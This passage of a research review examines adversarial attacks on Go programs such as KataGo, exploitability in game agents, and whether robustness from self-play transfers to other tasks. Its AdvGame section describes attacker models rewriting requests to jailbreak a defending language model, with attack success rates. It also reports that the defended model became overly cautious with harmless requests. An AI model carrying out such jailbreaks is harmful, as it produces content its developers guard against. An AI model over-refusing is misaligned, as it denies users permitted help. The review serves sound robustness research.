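Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

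More search helps KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true value could plausibly be between about 58% and 84%. At 10 million visits, KataGo would take more than an hour per move even on a fast home computer, so search is not a practical defence.

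The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. KataGo, one of the strongest Go players in the world, is therefore part of a cycle with amateurs. Some researchers had argued that such cycles in games like Go occur mainly at low levels of skill, and that strong players can more or less be ranked in order. This cycle is evidence against that view, although KataGo's ordinary match results would support it.

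The attack also works on other programs, but its success rate depends on who carries it out. The adversary had trained only against KataGo and still predicted KataGo's replies when playing other programs. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player this weak should win almost no games against superhuman opponents.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, did much better after studying the adversary's games and using its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would beat practically anyone. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other people have since used the strategy against several more programs, including FineArt and Sai. So the adversary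 had found a general strategy that people can learn and adapt, not just a sequence of moves that beats one network.

Timbers and colleagues had independently trained agents to exploit a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program. According to Wang and colleagues, these agents won 65% of games when the copy used 800 visits, a level at which it may or may not have been superhuman.

### Robustness measured by the attacker's cost

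Every Go program presumably has some weakness, since perfect play is out of reach. It matters how hard the weakness is to find. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, therefore define robustness partly by the computing power an attacker needs. In slightly simplified notation, the training-compute robustness of a policy $\pi$ at level $p$ is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{T}\,\{\,C(T) : \Pr[\pi_T \text{ beats } \pi] \ge 1-p\,\}.$$

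Here $T$ is a way of training an adversary, $C(T)$ is the compute it takes, and $\pi_T$ is the adversary it produces, which is allowed no more compute per move than the victim. For example, if someone uses 1,000 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day) to train an adversary that wins 80% of games, then the victim's robustness at the 20% level is at most 1,000 GPU-days. It may be less, since an attack that takes less compute might exist.

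A policy wins half of its games against itself, so an attacker can always reach a 50% win rate by repeating the victim's own training. The victim's training compute is therefore a natural scale for measuring attacks. An attacker that needs only 5% of that compute has found a weakness in the victim, whereas one that needs close to 100% has done little better than build an equal player.

The same study also defines a program as *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the right moment and without hindsight, could not consistently turn a loss into a win. It has high *inference-compute robustness* if more search quickly fixes its mistakes. The second definition is more speculative, but it separates an error that a little more search would correct from one that persists through millions of visits.

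### Training on attack positions

KataGo's developers responded quickly to the cyclic attack. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions in which the attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the May 2023 network, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games.

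But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it could then beat them again, winning 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked a network from December 2023 with another version of the cyclic adversary, which won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. In their summary, they report that further training against this kind of defence raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the compute that the defence had taken, but they give no visit count. The 92% figure probably applies to a fairly low count, as the win rates at 4,096 visits and above are all lower.

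Tseng and colleagues found a second weakness, unrelated to rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly offers the adversary two stones. It plays as if it could capture a stone in return, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids this, and a group that had seemed dead comes back to life. This happens even though KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. The gift adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. The researchers consider KataGo superhuman from about 64 visits.

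In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which favoured larger, more elongated rings. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its training started from an earlier adversary and took 293 more GPU-days, compared with about 41,500 for all of KataGo's training up to then.

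### Nine rounds of attack and defence

One objection to these results is that KataGo's developers devoted only a tiny share of training to the problem. Tseng and colleagues therefore did their own training, starting from the 2022 network. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the current adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. During the defence phases, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, which was meant to preserve its general strength.

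Given at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries. At 256 visits, it quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it trained with, but it rarely reached 100%, even though any amateur could counter that adversary's strategy.

The final version was still vulnerable to new opponents. The ninth adversary, trained against it with 26% of its compute, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

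Tseng and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker that had not taken part in the arms race. They took a very early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned the cyclic attack, and trained it directly against the final KataGo. It learned a new form of the same attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the victim's compute. But at 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training no longer helped.

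A low-search version of the defended KataGo takes little compute to exploit, even for an attacker that starts almost from scratch. The new adversary was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended program. The defended KataGo was much harder to exploit at high visit counts, and only the adversary that had been through all nine rounds managed it.

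The final, defended version of KataGo was also weaker than the undefended original, which won 66% of their games at 4,096 visits.

### A different type of network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to the cyclic attack probably all use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas of the board. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings of stones.

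To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. They estimated that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never played this program, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

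The vision transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, while the adversary had used more than four times as much compute in total, mostly in earlier training against KataGo. The result is good evidence that convolution isn't the only cause of the weakness, but it doesn't show that an adversary could beat a fully trained transformer with little compute.

### What the defences improved

| Victim | Victim's visits | Adversary | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's total compute as a share of the victim's |
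| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo 2022, undefended | 4,096 | Original cyclic | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo 2022, undefended | 10 million | Original cyclic | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | New cyclic | 81% | 5% |
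| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | Ninth-round cyclic | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic | 78% | 467% |

The figures come from Tseng and colleagues. They put the adversary's share at 10% for the original attack, while Wang and colleagues had estimated 14%.

Both kinds of adversarial training did some good. Known attacks almost stopped working, and defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. Search also became more useful. The undefended KataGo lost 72% of its games even with 10 million visits, while the defended versions lost between 27% and 56% with less than a hundredth as many visits. The difference between the December 2023 and May 2024 results should be treated with caution, because Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier adversary got stuck on a narrow form of the attack, and the later one also did better against the December network.

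None of the defended programs was human-robust. An amateur could defend against these attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring, and a human expert could carry out several of them. FAR.AI's own summary, *Beyond the Board* (2024), concludes that the robustness KataGo gained in the nine rounds did not transfer to unseen adversaries. This slightly overstates the result at high visit counts, where the newly trained adversary mostly failed.

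### KataGo since 2024

Published attack results cover KataGo networks only up to the one from May 2024. That month, KataGo's developers began releasing a larger and stronger type of network, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because doing so would have required changes to their software.

KataGo remains in use and under development. Its release *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* came out in May 2026, and *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses the program to evaluate positions. A recent version supports transformer networks, but the vision transformer experiment gives little reason to expect that this alone will remove the cyclic weakness. Nobody appears to have published a comparable attack on a network from 2025 or 2026. The current networks have had more training on attack positions than those of 2024, so they may well be harder to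 beat, but each earlier network also looked safe until someone trained a new adversary against it.

### League training in a fighting game

The Go programs all learned by playing against themselves, with or without an extra adversary. League training, which DeepMind used for StarCraft II, provides a wider range of opponents. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested how exploitable league-trained agents are in fighting games, which require much less compute.

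Li and colleagues ran their experiments in *Street Fighter II*, with both players controlling Ryu. The agents see only the screen image. Li and colleagues first trained an agent against the game's toughest built-in opponent, then continued with five methods in which two sides learn from each other. From each method, they took the highest-rated agent for the left side of the screen and the highest-rated agent for the right. They froze each agent and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving, and repeated this three times.

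| Training method | Best Elo rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 0.97 / 0.88 |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| Two independent learners | 1082 / 1164 | 0.96 / 0.91 |
| Two learners at different speeds | 1080 / 919 | 0.96 / 0.90 |
| Built-in opponent only | – | 0.99 / 0.99 |

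The last column, which Li and colleagues call exploitability, is the exploiter's win rate. Since both players use the same character, an equilibrium policy would hold any exploiter to about 0.5, not 0. League training lowered the win rate from 0.99 to 0.94, about a tenth of the way to 0.5. The resulting agent is not robust in any ordinary sense, since it still loses 94 of 100 games to an opponent trained to beat it.

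Even the small advantage over simpler methods is doubtful. Averaged over both sides, two independent learners also scored about 0.94, and PSRO's score was slightly lower, and therefore better, at about 0.93. Yet the league's best agents were rated hundreds of points above the independent learners. League training made agents much better at beating the other agents in the comparison, but not noticeably harder to exploit.

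People also found weaknesses in the agents, which could block when a human attacked but lost fairly consistently to some simple strategies, such as defending and then using well-timed low kicks.

This small league had one main agent and three exploiters on each side, with no human games to learn from, and trained for about 700 million steps. DeepMind's league was vastly larger and started from human play, so AlphaStar may have been much harder to exploit than the Street Fighter agents. Still, the experiment shows that a league structure does not guarantee robustness, and that a high rating within a group of agents is poor evidence of it.

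### Narrow self-play, network design or too little training

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely cause of the cyclic weakness, since the transformer had it too. This is plausible because a copy of KataGo shares its blind spot for rings and so rarely attacks them. But the transformer learned by the same kind of self-play as KataGo, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of self-play from those of deep learning in general.

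Narrow self-play explains why the weakness arose better than it explains why the weakness persisted. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo played many games in which misjudging a ring meant losing, but it still learned to handle only the kinds of ring it had met. To a person, the later attacks look like minor variations on the first. The network apparently never learned the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured from outside, which novices pick up quickly.

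Network design may still matter. Tseng and colleagues report that another group's Go program, which combines convolution with a transformer, was more robust than a purely convolutional one, though still vulnerable. Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activity was similar until the network's 26th layer, where a few components reacted very differently. Training on attack positions changed the same components. Retraining may therefore have adjusted a few parts of the network without giving it a better general method for judging groups, but this interpretation is tentative and based on few examples.

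The remaining possibility is that there hasn't been enough adversarial training. According to a comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo may have one or two bugs that more training would fix, or it may have so many errors that a new exploit will always be available no matter how many get fixed. The evidence is mixed. Most of the successful attacks are versions of a single idea, which suggests a few deep flaws. But the gift attack was unrelated to rings, and researchers found it as soon as they started from a less specialized adversary.

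More rounds would settle this, but they take a lot of compute. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. A method that finds weaknesses with less compute would therefore help the defender as well as the attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID. It searches, without training an opponent, for a varied set of situations that an agent handles badly, much like the algorithm that kept different kinds of Core War programs.

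### What an exact equilibrium would change

A defender of the third premise can point out that an exact equilibrium policy for Go could not be exploited. Each successful attack therefore proves that the victim had not reached equilibrium, but it doesn't show that training against learning opponents is the wrong approach.

This is correct, and the poker program Cepheus shows that it holds in practice. But the Alberta group could calculate how far Cepheus was from equilibrium. Go is far too large for that calculation, so KataGo's developers had to rely on its results against other players. Those results were superb and did not reveal the cyclic weakness. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness.

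In a game of this size, the premise therefore depends on the training method and on how much effort goes into attacking the resulting program. The Go researchers name several methods that might do better than ordinary self-play, including PSRO and the method behind DeepNash, the Stratego program. PSRO did poorly in *Street Fighter II*, which suggests that it is not an easy fix, at least at a small scale. Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the victim keep learning while others attack it. Libratus did something similar when it repaired its strategy during its match against the poker professionals. A defender who can find and fix a weakness faster than opponents can use it doesn't need an unexploitable policy, but has to keep making repairs.

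## Evidence from outside the training game

In Go, defended versions of KataGo stopped losing to the adversaries they had trained against but still lost to new ones, even though the rules and the board stayed the same. The fourth premise is the much stronger claim that an agent that is hard to exploit in its training game will also be harder to exploit in other settings. Researchers have often tested game-trained agents in new settings, but most of these tests don't measure resistance to an adversary.

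### Five kinds of generalization

The table uses a language model that has trained on two-player poker as an example.

| What is new after training | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The opponents or partners | It plays the same form of poker against strangers |
| The rules or the map | It plays with a larger deck |
| The game | It plays Stratego |
| The task, which has no opponent | It solves a problem in probability |
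| The task, which has an adversary of its own | It negotiates a contract with a seller who has studied its habits |

Only the last row is the claim at issue. Success in the other rows doesn't imply it, since someone who learned probability by playing poker may do better in a mathematics exam and still be easy to cheat when buying a car. Failure in the other rows is more informative, because if an agent can't cope with strangers in its own game, there is little reason to expect it to cope with them elsewhere.

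### New opponents and partners

OpenAI ran into this problem in 2017, when it trained simulated robots to wrestle and play other simple sports. According to *Competitive Self Play*, robots trained together developed policies tailored to one another and failed against opponents with different characteristics. The researchers then had each robot face several opponents, including policies from earlier in training and from parallel training runs.

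Melting Pot, a 2021 test suite from DeepMind, mainly tests how agents perform with unfamiliar co-players. Agents can practise in an environment for as long as they like, but are then tested there with agents they have never met. The suite has more than 80 such scenarios, many of them mixed-motive, and it revealed weaknesses in standard training methods that were not visible in their training scores. However, neither the unfamiliar agents in Melting Pot nor the human-written programs behind Digital Red Queen's generality score in Core War learned to beat the particular agent under test, so both tests measure average performance against strangers rather than exploitability.

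### Changed levels and race tracks

Samvelyan's thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, presents MAESTRO, a training method that varies the game level as well as the opponent. MAESTRO searches for combinations of level and opponent that the learning agent handles badly, as measured by regret, the gap between the best possible policy's score and the agent's. Because the best possible policy is unknown, MAESTRO has to estimate this gap.

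Levels and opponents need to be chosen together because the difficulty of one depends on the other. An empty room may be hardest against an opponent who attacks head-on, and a maze may be hardest against one who hides. The thesis illustrates this with a small table of regrets:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
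| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A program that picks the level with the highest average regret and then the opponent with the highest average regret chooses level 3 and opponent C, a combination with a regret of 0.4. The hardest combination is level 1 with opponent A, which has a regret of 0.6, although neither looks difficult on average.

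MAESTRO keeps past versions of the agent as opponents, with a separate list of difficult levels for each one. It usually picks the opponent whose list contains the level with the highest regret. Then it either trains the agent on a level from that list or generates a random new level. It uses the new level only to measure regret, and adds it to the list if the agent did badly.

Samvelyan tested MAESTRO on LaserTag, in which two players try to tag each other in a maze, and on a two-car racing game. The agents trained on random levels and then played on 13 LaserTag levels and 21 Formula 1 tracks that people had designed. MAESTRO did better overall than six combinations of existing methods, which chose levels and opponents separately. It also beat specialists trained only on the test level for the same number of updates. The specialists may have done worse because an agent that always trains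 on one level can explore too little and adapt too closely to its own copies.

MAESTRO's agents did well on changed maps, even against unfamiliar opponents. But those opponents came from other training methods and had not learned to beat MAESTRO's agents. The thesis proves that the agent would play an equilibrium strategy if training reached equilibrium, but it does not establish when that would happen.

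A later chapter shows how much the starting position can affect a program's performance. TiZero, which plays a football video game, trained for 45 days and outperformed earlier programs by a large margin. Samvelyan's search method, MADRID, then found many positions in which weaker programs would do better than TiZero. In some of them, TiZero was ineffective near the opponent's goal, misjudged the offside rule or scored own goals.

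### Driving policies trained by self-play

The best-known attempts to use self-play outside games are in driving. The main example is Gigaflow, which trains a driving policy in simulated traffic made up of copies of that policy (*Robust autonomy emerges from self-play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). *TerraZero* (2026) describes Gigaflow as the most comprehensive demonstration of self-play for driving. It says that self-play combined with randomly varied conditions made the policies robust to situations that differ from training, but notes that Gigaflow trains only on synthetic maps and with vehicles that all handle alike.

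This is evidence about changed maps and conditions. It doesn't show that robustness carries over from a game, because both the training and the tests involve driving. The other cars also aren't adversaries, since each has its own destination and a collision usually hurts both sides.

Later work suggests that self-play may teach a driver to expect too much cooperation. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and tested them on two standard benchmarks. The policies handled intersections without collisions in specially constructed scenarios, but they did worse than Gigaflow on the benchmarks, probably in part because they ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. A driver who wanted to cause an accident, for instance to claim insurance money, could exploit that reliance.

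Self-play can also leave a policy poorly prepared for human drivers, who are new partners to it. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies the difference between such policies' behaviour and that of humans as one of the main obstacles to using them on real roads. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, observe that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that work well among copies of a policy but are incompatible with people, much as separately trained Hanabi teams develop incompatible hints. They add a small amount of human driving data to the training and report that the resulting policies coordinate with recorded human drivers that were not in the training data, but recorded drivers can't look for weaknesses in a policy.

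It is also unclear how much self-play contributes. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy that trained alongside copies of itself with one that was the only learner on the road. Their average scores across six driving evaluations were comparable, even though the self-play policy had received twice as many updates. Self-play may still help by exposing the policy to more kinds of situations. In an example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car starts close to the edge of the road. A policy trained by self-play slows down and steers back, while one trained to imitate expert drivers runs off the road, since experts rarely get into that position. But the policy could have learned this without opponents, for example by starting some training runs near the edge.

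### Language models in unseen games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained several small language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. One network plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. At the end of a game, the reward $R$ is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The training algorithm reinforces each player's responses according to

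$$A = R - b_{G,p},$$

where $b_{G,p}$ is a running average of the rewards for role $p$ in game $G$. Suppose the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe averages 0.3 and the other player −0.3. A win then counts 0.7 for the first player but 1.3 for the second, for whom winning is harder. When Liu and colleagues left out this correction, the model gradually stopped writing any reasoning, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

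They list seven unseen games among their tests and give detailed results for three. The table shows win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that had no special training for these games:

| Unseen game | Base model | Ordinary instruction-tuned model | Base model after self-play on three games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snake | 7.8% | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Pig Dice | 0.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
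| Truth and Deception | 49.6% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

The self-play model far outperformed the base model, but an instruction-tuned model without self-play training did almost as well. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to follow instructions and make sensible moves. In the negotiation game, which was part of the training, the self-play model won only 33.2% of its games against Gemini, compared with 46.2% for the instruction-tuned model.

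The Pig Dice results also show that testing against a single opponent can be misleading. A version of the model trained only on negotiation won 98.6% of its games against Gemini but 1.1% against the versions trained on tic-tac-toe or poker, so Gemini was evidently a very weak opponent at this game. These tests show some transfer of skill to other games, but they don't show whether the model became harder to exploit in them, because none used an opponent that had learned to beat the model.

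### From games to tasks without an opponent

The earliest well-known example of transfer to a task without an opponent comes from OpenAI's wrestling robots. A robot that had learned sumo by self-play stayed upright in a simulated wind, which it had never experienced, while robots that had learned only to walk fell over immediately. OpenAI describes this result but gives no numbers.

The comparison doesn't show that the robot needed an adversary to learn to withstand wind. A sumo robot gets pushed in every game, whereas the walking robots had presumably never been pushed. A robot that trained alone while random forces pushed it might have done just as well. Withstanding wind also did not reliably predict resistance to an opponent. One of the sumo robots from the same project usually fell over when Gleave and colleagues' adversary knelt in the ring.

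In 2019, OpenAI ran a broader test on agents that had learned to play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. It trained them further on five tasks without opponents, which tested abilities such as counting objects and building shelters. The hide-and-seek agents had a modest advantage in three of the five tasks over agents that had started from scratch or from a different type of pretraining. The experiment measured whether the game helped agents learn other tasks, which is a weaker form of transfer than handling a new task without further training.

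SPIRAL tests transfer without further training. Liu and colleagues gave their models eight sets of questions, six in mathematics and the other two in science and general knowledge. They also trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model, as a comparison. The table shows average scores in percent:

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
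| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 percentage points from self-play. The other two, which had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason, gained only 1.4 and 2.0. Training on Kuhn poker alone brought the smallest model's average to 43.4, so adding tic-tac-toe and negotiation made little difference.

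To find out what carried over, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for particular habits of reasoning in the games and in the mathematics solutions. Late in training, the trained model reasoned case by case in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which is unsurprising because few mathematics problems call for it. These figures are consistent with transfer, but they don't show that the habits caused the higher scores.

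Ramesh and colleagues reported that Hanabi-trained models improved on number guessing and long texts, and these gains also belong in this category. A mathematics problem doesn't change in response to the model's weaknesses. A model that gets better at working through cases might also get better at spotting lies, but it might equally get better at finding reasons to believe them.

### Whether uninformative rewards explain the gains

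Even the claim that games improved the models' reasoning is open to doubt. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that some models improve at mathematics even when the rewards in training are uninformative, possibly because the models already have useful reasoning habits and almost any reinforcement learning makes them use those habits more often. If so, SPIRAL's gains might have little to do with what the games teach.

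Liu and colleagues respond with three further training runs on the same games. In one, the model played against an opponent that moved at random, so its rewards depended largely on luck, and its performance collapsed. This is evidence against the idea that any reward would improve performance. It isn't a perfect control, though, because sensible moves still win more often against a random player, and a more stable run might have produced gains.

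In the other two runs, the model played against a fixed opponent, either Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite or a model from Mistral. The trained model improved at first, then levelled off, and its reasoning improved less than with self-play. This is better evidence that the choice of opponent matters, because the games and the type of reward were the same. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had found ways to exploit the fixed opponents and stopped learning.

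The result of the run against Gemini may have another explanation. The model won none of its games at the first checkpoint and 37.5% at the second. While it loses every game, the running average in the formula approaches −1, so $A$ is close to zero and the model learns almost nothing. In self-play, about half of the players win at every stage, so it may have worked better simply because it always provides both wins and losses to learn from.

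Imitating well-played games, with no rewards and no opponent to adapt to, accounts for over half of the smallest model's gain (5.7 of 10.5 points). For Octothinker, it accounts for only 1.2 of 8.0 points.

Together, these runs make it unlikely that uninformative rewards explain all of the improvement. The most direct control would be self-play in which a coin flip decides who gets the reward. If the model still improved by about ten points, the improvement would not depend on who won the games. SPIRAL also reports no run with the same amount of reinforcement learning on puzzles without an opponent, which would show whether competition is necessary.

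### Rewarding general reasoning

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, point out that a win doesn't reveal whether the winner reasoned in a way that is useful elsewhere. A poker player can win by remembering that kings beat queens or by working out the expected value of each bet, and SPIRAL rewards both equally. STRATAGEM therefore uses GPT-4 to rate the reasoning in each game and changes the formula to

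$$A_{\text{mod}} = A \cdot \varphi + 0.2\,\psi.$$

Here $\varphi$ runs from 0 for reasoning that is specific to the game to 1 for general principles, and $\psi$ runs from −1 to 1 depending on whether the reasoning improves from turn to turn. A win with $A = 0.8$ counts as 1.0 if $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are both 1, and as 0 if they are both 0. The same multiplication removes the penalty for a loss when the reasoning was entirely game-specific, which seems odd.

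Feng and colleagues used the same three games and Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's score rose from 10% to 20% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 50% to 60% on AMC 2023, an easier one. Both competitions have few problems. AIME has 30, so the model went from three correct answers to six. On HumanEval, a programming test, its score rose by about 10 points to 78%.

Feng and colleagues also ran SPIRAL themselves, with mixed results. It scored about 18 points above the base model on Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, but five points below it on AMC 2023, at 45%. Liu and colleagues had reported a 19-point gain on AMC 2023. The difference may be partly chance, since five points is only two problems. The rerun may also have been much shorter. Feng and colleagues report about 30 GPU-hours for their training, while the original took 25 hours on eight GPUs, or 200 GPU-hours.

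On the three unseen games, STRATAGEM won more often than the rerun of SPIRAL, but each test had only ten matches, and the largest difference was two wins. The results are also weaker evidence about games than SPIRAL's, because part of the reward comes from GPT-4's assessments of reasoning quality. Like SPIRAL, STRATAGEM measures how well a model reasons, not how well it resists an attack.

### Training against attackers in the target domain

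To protect a language model from people who try to talk it into harmful answers, developers can train it directly against such attempts. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called AdvGame. An attacker model rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and a defender model answers the new version. The defender should help only with the harmless requests. Both models keep learning, and a third model judges which of two answers is better.

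Paulus and colleagues avoid two features of ordinary self-play. They use separate networks for the attacker and the defender, because a model that can write good attacks may itself produce harmful text if prompted in the right way. They also don't make the game zero-sum, because an attacker that gained whenever the defender did badly could win by confusing it into writing nonsense, and the defender would learn little about real attacks. Instead, the attacker is rewarded when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Another check makes sure that the attacker hasn't changed the subject.

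Attacks on the trained defenders succeeded much less often, whether they came from fixed collections or from established methods that adapted to the finished model. The two best versions of AdvGame cut the success rate of two methods that write readable prompts from between 40% and 50% to around 10%. Protection was weaker against a method that produces unreadable strings of characters, which the training wasn't designed to counter.

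The defenders kept most of their general ability and improved on some tests. The main drawback was that the Llama model became too cautious on one test of harmless requests that look like attacks. It complied with almost all of them before training but only about 70% to 80% afterwards. On another test of the same kind, it became slightly more helpful.

In a comparison run, Paulus and colleagues stopped the attacker from improving, and the defender ended up less robust, with about the same general ability. This supports training against opponents that learn, at least in this domain. It doesn't support the fourth premise, because the defender trained on the same task in which it was later attacked. Of the five kinds of generalization, AdvGame shows robustness to new opponents, even though the task is not a conventional game. However, the main tests did not include a new attacker trained by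 reinforcement learning against the finished defender, the kind of test that the defended Go programs failed.

For known types of attack, direct training like this seems better than hoping for transfer from poker. Transfer would matter most where developers can't train agents against the real attacks in advance, because the task is new or nobody has thought of the attacks yet.

### An experiment that would test the premise

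A decisive experiment would combine features that the existing studies have only separately:

1. Start with several copies of one language model. Train half of them on adversarial games, with opponents that learn, and the other half with the same amount of computing power on similar games and puzzles without an adversary.
2. Freeze all the copies and choose a task that has nothing to do with the games. None of the copies should have practised it.
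3. Train a new attacker against each copy, with the same budget for each, and measure how much the copy's score falls.

The task could be a version of Anthropic's route-planning experiment that replaces the lying scout with an attacker that learns which lies the agent believes.

Each copy needs its own attacker. An attacker trained only against the control group would learn that group's weaknesses, and the game-trained copies might look robust just because they had different weaknesses. The researchers should also record how much training each attacker needed.

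The score without an attacker matters as well, as these invented figures show:

| Model | Score without an attacker | Score against its own attacker | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control group | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Game-trained, outcome A | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Game-trained, outcome B | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Game-trained, outcome C | 45 | 40 | 5 |

Outcome A would support the premise. In outcome B, the model does better under attack than the control group, but only because it is better at the task overall, as expected if games improve only reasoning. In outcome C, the model loses little because it has learned to distrust everyone, including the honest scouts.

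None of the studies discussed here meets all the conditions:

| Study | Comparison with similar training without adversaries | Test task unrelated to training | Attacker adapted to the finished agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, sumo in wind | No, the walking robots had a different task | Partly | No |
| *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, MAESTRO | No, the other methods also used opponents | No | No |
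| *DriveZero* | Roughly, but with half as many updates | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues, SPIRAL | Partly, through imitation | Yes | No |
| Feng and colleagues, STRATAGEM | No | Yes | No |
| Paulus and colleagues, AdvGame | Partly, with an attacker that didn't improve | No | Yes |

Many research groups could run the game training itself, since SPIRAL took about a day on eight GPUs for a small model. The attackers could require far more compute, as they did in the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go.
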